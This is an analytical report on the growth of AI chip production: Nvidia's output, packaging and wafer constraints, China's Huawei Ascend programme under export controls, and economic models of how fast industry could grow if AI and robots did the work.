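| 2024 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
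| 2025 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

In 2024 nearly all the growth in the computing power Nvidia sold came from selling more chips, but since then most of it has come from better chips. In 2026 Nvidia sells 1.31 times as many chips as in 2025, each with about 1.97 times the rated performance, for 2.58 times the total computing power.

Computing power also grew faster than the number of chips sold for the other designers that Epoch AI covers. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, total sales rose from 2.25 million chips to 2.70 million, or 1.20-fold, while total computing power rose 2.86-fold.

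Newer AI chips perform better partly because they contain more silicon. An H100 has one large logic die, while Blackwell and its successor Rubin have two. The rest of the improvement comes from design, denser circuits and lower-precision arithmetic. Measured in large dies, Nvidia's output rose about 1.9-fold in 2025 and should rise about 1.5-fold in 2026. Factory output is therefore growing faster than the number of chips but more slowly than the number of H100e.

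For the same reason, the comparison with fighters makes the chip industry's growth look more impressive than it is, since the wartime figures are only counts of aircraft. Measured by number of chips, Nvidia's output is growing more slowly than artillery shell production did after 2022. Packaging capacity may be the fairest measure because it reflects both the number of packages and their size. It has roughly doubled each year since 2024, which is still fast for an industry that isn't being forced to expand.

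Growth will probably slow somewhat. Epoch AI's estimate of nearly 100 million H100e from Nvidia in 2028 implies about 2.1-fold growth a year from 2026. Much of that growth depends on Nvidia's design schedule, including its Feynman generation, which should ship in 2028 with stacked logic dies. A government can't get a new chip design finished two years early by ordering it, even if it pays for more packaging lines.

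### Power for the finished servers

A power shortage can leave finished chips in warehouses, though it doesn't reduce chip output. According to Epoch AI's data, a B300, Nvidia's main Blackwell Ultra chip, is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100. At that rating, the 5.9 million chips of 2026 would draw about 8.3 GW at full load, up from about 4.9 GW for those sold in 2025. If the rest of the server and the cooling add another 50%, Nvidia's 2026 sales would require about 12 GW of new supply.

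That is a lot to build in a year, but it is only about 1% of American generating capacity. In an emergency, a government could cut off other users at peak hours, give data centers priority for grid connections, and waive permits for power plants. Compulsion works better for power than for lithography because large amounts of electricity already go to other uses. The chips may also become more efficient. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, and even half of that gain would allow much more computing with the same power.

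### What diverting wafers would achieve

In an emergency, a state could divert wafer production from phones and cars to AI chips. Phones are the better target because their best processors use the same 3 nm and 5 nm lines as leading AI chips, and Apple and Nvidia are TSMC's dominant customers for advanced capacity. Most car chips come from older processes that can't make leading AI chips. How much AI could gain depends on the share of leading-edge wafers it already uses, which can be roughly estimated in two ways.

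One way to estimate wafer use is to start from the number of chips. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 contain about 11.8 million large dies. If Nvidia uses 60% of the silicon in AI chips, roughly its share of computing power, the industry needs nearly 20 million dies. A wafer fits about 65 dies of 800 mm². The industry would use 25,000 wafers a month if every die worked, or 39,000 if only 64% did.

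The other estimate starts from packaging. CoWoS capacity averages about 100,000 wafers a month in 2026 if it rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000. If logic dies cover half the area of each wafer, AI uses 50,000 logic wafers a month at perfect yield and 78,000 at 64% yield. This estimate is higher partly because chips that TSMC packages late in 2026 will ship in 2027.

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity by process, so the table tries three totals for its 3 nm and 5 nm lines combined.

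| AI wafers a month | Share of 200,000 | Share of 300,000 | Share of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| 50,000 | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| 78,000 | 39% | 26% | 20% |

Logic wafers are the largest reserve a state could draw on. In the middle case, AI uses 17% of them. If a government gave it half of the remaining wafers, AI's supply would rise 3.5-fold, to 175,000 wafers a month. Even in the least favorable case in the table, it would rise 1.8-fold.

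But there would not be enough packaging capacity or HBM to use most of those extra dies. Packaging 175,000 logic wafers a month would take about 350,000 CoWoS wafers, which is more than even the optimistic figure for the end of 2027, and the chips would need 3.5 times as much HBM. Diverting wafers would raise AI chip output more in later years, because packaging capacity is growing faster than the number of EUV machines. By then, AI companies would be outbidding phone makers for wafers even without a government order.

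Diverting capacity at older fabs might help sooner. The interposer under the dies is usually a passive piece of silicon, so fabs that now make car chips could make more interposers. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the large cloud companies are already turning to capacity at Amkor, an American packaging firm, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specializes in older processes. But a shortage of car chips could stop the car plants that a government might want to use to make robots.

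### Public money and its limits

Public finance would be most useful for toolmakers. Packaging equipment makers are in a similar position to the machine-tool firms of 1940, and a state could copy the Defense Plant Corporation by ordering a pool of packaging machines in advance. If the emergency never came, the state would be left with machines that might not suit the next generation of packages. But it would lose much less than it would on an idle fab, and the pool could save most of the seven to nine months that new lines now wait for machines.

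The United States would find this much harder to do for lithography, since ASML is in the Netherlands and most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. Governments could pay ASML and its suppliers to expand beyond their current plans. But ASML says some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, so fear of weak demand probably isn't holding it back. China can't buy EUV machines and has to work around different limits.

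Denain and Rivière put the speedup in growth from past emergencies at a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, but a lower factor is easier to defend for AI chips because companies have already taken many of the measures that a government would order. TSMC's higher target for 2026 amounted to a factor of 1.18, and the most optimistic figure for 2027 is 1.3 times the low target. A factor of 1.2 to 1.3 would raise growth from 2.1-fold a year to between 2.5- and 2.7-fold. After two years, annual output of computing power would be 44% to 69% higher than without the emergency. This assumes that the government ordered the packaging machines before the emergency began, since otherwise more than half of the first year would pass before they arrived.

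## China's AI chip programme as a case of state urgency

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. China's response is the closest thing to a live test of state urgency in chip production. Chinese governments have supplied money and steered buyers towards domestic chips, and the leading designer, Huawei, has raised output quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power will be less than 4% of that of the chips Nvidia sells that year.

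### What the state and Huawei did

State money arrived well before the controls. The memory maker CXMT began in 2016 as a project of the city of Hefei, whose investment funds provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that the city kept its stake through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had an accumulated deficit of about 37 billion yuan. The national Big Fund has added $2 billion, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

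Huawei has been building its own fabs, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker it created, copies foreign machines. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Beijing also steered demand. It told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia chips to their overseas operations, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. But American regulators required Chinese customers to use their Nvidia chips only in China, so shipments of Nvidia's H200 stalled at customs. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. One estimate put it at 66% in 2024. Huawei therefore has something close to guaranteed orders, which American toolmakers lacked in 1940.

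Stockpiling contributed more to output than any of this. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, partly by buying about $500 million of wafers through a shell company. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement.

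### Estimating output from memory

Huawei publishes little about its production, so Epoch AI estimates it from the supply of memory, the scarcest input. It estimates how much memory Huawei could get from each source and divides by the amount each chip needs. The H100e figures below follow from Epoch AI's total and its rating of the Ascend 950 at about half an H100.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100e |
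|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total is 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e.

The stockpile estimate shows how the method works. Epoch AI assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and that 80% of chips survive packaging:

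Huawei's stockpile: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB

Used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

Chips the rest can supply: 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000

Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to 430,000. The 280,000 is the difference between two large estimates, so small errors in either can change it a lot. The figure would be only 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks, and 410,000 if it got 90%.

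The smuggling estimate is weaker still, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It is based on the unusual revenue of two Samsung distributors that others have accused of smuggling, converted to memory at $15 per GB. At that price, memory for the 80,000 chips for 2026 would cost only about $115 million. But *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that smuggled memory can cost several times more than the normal price. At three times the assumed price, the same revenue would buy memory for fewer than 30,000 chips.

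Estimates of Chinese HBM production depend most on timing assumptions. Epoch AI treats each year's wafer figure for CXMT as the rate reached in December and allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. Multiplying the December rate by 12 would instead give enough HBM for nearly a million chips.

Half of Epoch AI's total is based on Huawei's plan. In March 2026, RTHK (2026) reported, citing insiders, that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of its 950PR chips that year, with full shipments starting only in the second half. If nearly all of them shipped in those six months, Huawei would have to deliver about 125,000 a month, almost twice its 2025 average for all Ascend chips. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but that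 figure is also Huawei's own expectation, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Revenue provides a separate check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026. In the spring, Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Dividing the 2026 revenue by 1.5 million gives $8,000 a chip, down from about $9,300 in 2025, even though the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20%. Cheaper memory in the 950PR could explain the fall, or the estimate could be too high.

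Even with these uncertainties, Huawei's output would be far below Nvidia's. If Huawei made only half the planned 950PRs and none of the chips with Chinese HBM, it would produce the equivalent of about 570,000 H100s, or 2.5% of Nvidia's output. At the top of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is 6%.

Dies are also easy to confuse with chips. In 2025 The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so the plan was for up to about 800,000 910Cs and was not an early version of the 1.5 million figure.

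### Three years of output

Patel and colleagues estimate Ascend production at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and 805,000 in 2025. The table converts these figures to computing power by counting each 910C as 0.79 H100e, the value implied by Epoch AI's total, and each 910B as half that. It treats all the 2024 chips as 910Bs.

| Year | Ascend chips | Multiplier | H100e | Multiplier | Share of Nvidia's H100e |
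|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | | 200,000 | | 6% |
| 2025 | 805,000 | 1.59 | 580,000 | 2.9 | 6.5% |
| 2026 | 1,500,000 | 1.86 | 880,000 | 1.5 | 3.8% |

The number of chips grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, but computing power grew more slowly, and Huawei lost ground to Nvidia. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them made by TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 mm², probably to get more working dies from each wafer. The table slightly understates the 950's capability, because the chip can do 8-bit arithmetic that the 910C doesn't support natively. Even so, unit counts alone would make 2026 look like the program's best year.

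### From wafers to memory

Until 2025, Huawei's main difficulty was getting logic dies. SMIC struggled to make them without EUV machines, so Huawei made up the shortfall with its stockpile of TSMC dies. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity soon and HBM to limit production in 2026. We can now compare their forecast with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Forecast in September 2025 | Epoch AI's later estimate |
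|---|---|
| 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 |
| Foreign HBM runs out by the end of 2025 | Enough left for about 430,000 chips |
| Chinese HBM for 250,000–300,000 chips in 2026 | 240,000 |
| Under 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | 1.5 million |
| Slower memory is unsuitable for leading models | Half of all Ascends use it |

Patel and colleagues correctly identified the bottleneck but underestimated total output, mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that didn't need HBM. It probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. The 950PR handles prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer. Smuggling doesn't explain the underestimate, since Epoch AI's total would still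 be about 1.27 million without any smuggled memory.

Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it for large-scale use. Anyone who uses a component ceiling can make the same mistake, because the ceiling applies to one design, and designers can respond to a shortage by changing the design. The substitution did reduce bandwidth. The 950PR, which uses the slower memory, makes up half of Huawei's chips in 2026 but supplies only about 31% of their memory bandwidth.

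The near-perfect match between Patel and colleagues' forecast for Chinese HBM and Epoch AI's figure is weaker support for the forecast than it appears. Patel and colleagues assumed the 910C, which uses eight HBM stacks, while the 950DT uses four, so Epoch AI's figure implies far fewer stacks than they expected. The two estimates also share sources, since Epoch AI takes its stockpile and wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

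SMIC seems to make enough wafers for now. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million good dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth are lost in packaging. A wafer has room for roughly 140 dies. If 40% of them work, Huawei needs about 4,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. Even at 20,000 wafers a month, the Ascend 950 would take a fifth of the supply.

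SMIC also takes longer than TSMC to make each chip. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. To deliver 100,000 chips a month, Huawei therefore needs 800,000 in progress, while a TSMC customer would need 300,000. If SMIC started more wafers on the day of an emergency at the end of 2027, the extra chips would be ready around the start of September 2028.

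### How much HBM China can make

CXMT makes most of China's HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate how many of its wafers go into HBM at the end of each year:

| Year-end | HBM wafers a month | Multiplier | Share of CXMT's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 6.0 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.8 | 20% |

CXMT could move wafers to HBM faster, but ordinary memory is more profitable during the current shortage, and a wafer yields more than three times as much ordinary memory as HBM. The company's plans for the money from its stock-market listing don't mention HBM. State funds own more than 30% of CXMT, so Beijing doesn't seem to have fully used its authority here. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push harder over time.

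If Beijing ordered more lines converted to HBM, most of the resulting HBM would fail. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for an older type of HBM pass testing and that 70% of the output survives stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%. Matching the roughly 70% yield of the market leader, SK Hynix, would nearly triple output from the same number of wafers. CXMT's engineers can probably learn much of how to raise the yield only by making HBM, which is a reason for Beijing to order production early and accept the waste.

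In late October, Reuters' sources said that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E, a newer type of high-bandwidth memory, within two months, at a yield of only 20% to 30%. One source said that the samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on imported equipment. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes small-scale production as already under way.

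No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of November 25, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks too high for 2026. Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the maker, so some of it may come from a source that outsiders haven't counted.

Other evidence from the autumn points to a shortage. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought the next Ascend forward by three quarters, to early 2027, but admitted that supply can't keep up with demand. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that in September CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation memory process. The products it unveiled were LPDDR, which would help make more chips like the 950PR but wouldn't directly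 increase the supply of HBM.

### Why more memory won't be enough

Epoch AI breaks the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two parts, the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory disadvantage shrinks to less than a sixth of its present size, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte of memory more than triples, which cancels much of the gain. By 2028, Huawei would make about a million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output, though its own output would nearly triple each year from 2026.

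Lithography limits the performance of each chip. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, so it will have to get most of the gain by putting more silicon in each package.

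### The less pessimistic reading

Huawei's best option is to connect more chips. Its new SuperPoD system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. On paper, a full system has about 17 times the peak arithmetic speed of a rack of Nvidia's B300s. Data sent between distant chips passes through shared parts of the network, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps most traffic local. That software is improving. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek once gave up on training a model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site, but in April 2026 it released V4, a model optimized for Ascend.

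Larger systems can make better use of chips, but they don't add any to the national total. All the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill about 130 SuperPoDs.

China's position is somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic when a model is generating text. Huawei's 2026 chips together have 5% to 6% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also suggested that the two companies might be tied on bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. But China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the 950DT's indicated price above $37,000. At that price, Huawei offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia. The higher price is for a complete card, so the comparison isn't exact, but Huawei probably offers less bandwidth per dollar than Nvidia.

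Packaging is more promising, since China has large, experienced packaging firms and can still import many of the tools. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity while designers join smaller dies in advanced packages. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, starting with phone chips, but doesn't plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will. At the same defect rate, only about 1% of stacks made from the largest AI dies would work.

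Rapid memory expansion is the most important part of the optimistic case. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, intends to use half of a new plant for DRAM and is moving into HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where Chinese firms start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei's output would have to grow 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year after 2028, close to the average growth in American tank production from 1940 to 1943. Its 2030 output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

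### Money and authority without the machines

China has expanded quickly where it could buy or already owned the equipment, as with ordinary memory and SMIC's wafers, and slowly where a foreign supplier controls a machine or a skill that takes years to reproduce. The wartime American rubber program could build plants for a known process, but China has to develop the machines too. For advanced lithography, that will probably take until after 2030, at least eight years after the first export controls.

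Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026. They openly argue for tighter controls, and their 2026 figure assumes that SMIC would give nearly all its leading-edge capacity to Ascend. The 2025 estimate is easier to believe because most of the dies already existed.

The growth of China's AI chip production since 2022 doesn't cleanly show how much state urgency speeds up production, because the export controls that made chips urgent also took away the means of making them. The programme is a better guide to a country that has lost its main suppliers than to the United States, which can still buy from ASML and TSMC. It probably understates what China could do if the state fully compelled its companies to prioritise AI chips, since CXMT still uses most of its wafers for more profitable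 products.

But recent growth partly reflects a stockpile of foreign HBM that China can use only once. Chips with foreign HBM make up about a third of Huawei's 2026 production and 43% of that production's computing power. Epoch AI projects that output using only Chinese HBM won't pass the 2026 total until 2028. Huawei can fill some of the gap with smuggled HBM and more chips like the 950PR, which uses slower memory, but its published plans through 2029 don't include another chip of that kind.

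Buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the export controls did more for China's AI chip supply than several years of investment in making it domestically. The 7 million HBM stacks that Samsung shipped in the last month before the controls could supply about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses, nearly three times as many as Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in all of 2026.

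## How fast growth could be if AI and robots did the work

The forecasts so far assume that people design, build and run the factories. That limits growth, because a country can build factories much faster than it can raise and train workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. Investing much more wouldn't help for long, since nobody would be free to staff the new plants. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could produce their own workers, and growth would be limited by how fast physical capital (factories, machines, power plants) can reproduce itself.

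### Forethought's three stages

In their study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving each person advice. Next, robots take over physical work, including the work of making robots. Finally, very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

They expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold (Forethought's summary puts this "within a few years"). The estimate multiplies three gains:

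| Gain | Factor | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to physical jobs once AI does their old ones |

The product is 12, which they round to 10, but the premises allow a wide range. The studies behind the second row imply a gain of 1.7 to 3.7. Output rises 2.6-fold with the low figures and no change in the number of manual workers, and 15-fold with the high figures. A reader of Forethought's post doubted the third row, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Another objection was that a few exceptional workers may be far better than these studies suggest, which would make the gain larger.

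A tenfold increase looks too high for chips and robots. The gains overlap, since a top firm may owe part of its lead to better workers or newer equipment. Better advice also doesn't add machines, so a chip plant whose lithography machines already run day and night can't make ten times as many wafers because its staff have improved.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number, using today's physical technology and abundant AI labor. Their preferred method compares the value of factories with what those factories add each year:

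$5.4 trillion of capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year ≈ 2.1 years

These figures are for American manufacturing in 2022. The cost of robots would lengthen the doubling time, but running the factories around the clock could shorten it, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut it by another factor of two to four. They conclude that the first doubling would take about a year or less. Their method slightly overestimates the time because it ignores compounding. If new factories immediately helped to build others, 2.1 years would become 1.4. But the method also underestimates the time by counting food, medicine and clothing as output that could be used to build factories.

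Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, at twice the usual productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back a price of $100,000 in five months. That price assumes the factory's cost is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, builders would have to pay for a new factory with a single year's output and finish it much faster than they do now. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

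They place less weight on this calculation. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix's final estimate for the real world is a few years. The shorter figure is best read as an estimate for an economy that has already automated its factories.

### The maximum growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, replaces the single ratio with a model of the whole economy. Binder combines the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, with data on how much capital each sector holds and how fast that capital wears out. The model gives the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

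In symbols, the calculation looks for the largest g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists each sector's yearly output. A gives the materials used up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and K the capital needed to produce one unit a year. Only one mix of sectors can sustain the maximum growth rate.

A hypothetical economy with two products, steel and machines, shows how this works. In a year, one machine can make either eight tonnes of steel or one new machine. Each new machine contains two tonnes of steel, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

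Suppose the economy has 100 machines. If 80 make machines, they need 160 tonnes of steel a year, which is exactly what the other 20 can supply. The economy makes 80 machines a year and loses 10, for a net gain of 70, so its growth rate is 0.70 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in 12 months. Any other split gives slower growth, because either steel or machine-making capacity lies idle.

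Binder's model does the same for 398 sectors and adds the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. At that price, a robot working almost nonstop in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

| Use of existing plant | Growth rate, free labor | With robot and computing costs | With ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
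| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency, around the clock with maintenance stops | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

The central figure for growth in an emergency is 0.788 a year before rounding, which means multiplying by 2.2 each year and doubling in just under 11 months. American fighter production grew faster in the Second World War, but that was one product taking resources from the rest of the economy, whereas this figure is for all of heavy industry growing together.

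In such an economy, machinery would rise from today's 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centers 0.5%, so even a tenfold error in their cost would leave a doubling time of 18 months.

### Delays, depletion and consumption

Binder then adds the main things that would slow growth, here with emergency use of plant:

| Added to the model | Growth rate | Doubling time |
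|---|---|---|
| Robot and computing costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Delays can substantially slow a fast-growing economy because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. If each new machine in the steel-and-machine economy took six months to start work, growth would fall from 0.70 to about 0.52 a year. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six-month figure fits a factory that takes a year to build, because its materials arrive gradually and wait about six months on average.

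Metal supplies would slow growth only slightly. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require mining roughly as much again, from poorer ore. But Binder estimates that worse deposits of all metals together would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a much bigger constraint. Building five times today's capital would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain.

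The 0.70 in the table probably understates how much replacing fossil fuels would slow growth. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a fully electric economy directly, using projected 2030 costs, growth falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. These rates imply doubling times of 17 and 18 months before any construction delays, and four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running all night. In *Energy and Growth*, Lemoine (2025) concludes from economic theory that long-run growth needs an energy source that factories can manufacture, such as solar panels. Those panels must either return enough energy on the energy invested in them or be made by robots that are themselves made from robots and energy.

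Consumption lowers growth most, but it is also the easiest part for a government to change. Binder uses a standard rule for how much a society should save:

growth rate with consumption = (g − ρ) ÷ η

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 0.10 and η at 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 becomes about 0.33, close to the figure in the table. A state that treated the build-out as an emergency would ration consumption and stay nearer to 0.59. Binder expects competition to push in the same direction, since a country that reinvested everything would have twice the production of an equally large rival that reinvested half after only two years.

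### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too few machine shops and too many retail stores. Binder models the shift to the right mix using a simpler table of 71 sectors, and finds that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation, and again about two years later. Energy grows slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand.

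The steel-and-machine economy behaves similarly if it starts with the wrong mix. Suppose 60 machines make steel, 40 make machines, and none can switch. The best plan is to put every new machine into machine-making until there are four machines making machines for every one making steel, which takes 1.8 years. Steel output falls by a sixth during that time. It reaches twice its starting level only after three years, and then doubles every 12 months.

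Construction delays account for much of the four years in Binder's model. Without them, energy output would double in 2.4 years under emergency use of plant. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since much of that capital is housing and most of it is still in use. The plans to convert car factories could still greatly increase the output of one product without adding much to the energy supply.

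Binder expects the number of robots to go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. That isn't far above what Denain and Rivière consider possible with human workers, so automation may make little difference to robot numbers in the first three years. It would instead keep growth going at a stage when wartime industries had begun to slow down.

### Why the rates could be too low

Binder deliberately holds technology fixed at 2017 methods, which firms chose when labor was expensive. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne, so it might suit an economy with cheap robots better. Binder estimates that with such changes, limited to methods that factories have already used or could readily adopt, the doubling time would be four to eight months before accounting for resource depletion and consumption.

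New technology could shorten the doubling time further. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects robots to double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. In a middle case of three doublings, with a first doubling time of one year, the first eightfold increase would take three years, the next 18 months and the one after that nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so it has to break down before then. But a forecast that assumes a constant growth rate could still be badly wrong by the fourth or fifth year.

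Davidson and Hadshar guess that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. One reader of Forethought's post called the whole analysis "systematically too slow", arguing that evolution hasn't found the fastest possible design, so a superintelligence should be able to beat it. Another reader replied that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels generate as much energy as it took to make them, which now takes about a year. A third pointed out that duckweed, which also gets its energy from sunlight, doubles in days.

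Binder discusses this limit in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate enough energy to make another. Binder calculates that a very light solar system, built to last one year instead of 25, could do this in roughly ten days, even with storage and 1,000 km of power lines. The design relies on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes on a large scale. It shows that physics allows much faster growth than today's industry achieves, but a forecast for the next five years would also have to estimate when someone will develop the cells and build the factories for them.

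### Could chips hold everything back?

The most specific case for slower growth comes from an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that this would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity over the next two to three years from an expected 14% to only 17% to 18%, even with capable humanoid robots.

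Much of the argument is that making chips and expanding production take time. A wafer can take months to pass through a plant, and engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail, because thousands of steps interact in ways no one can fully simulate. ASML's suppliers also need time to expand. Robots would add little, since advanced plants already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair.

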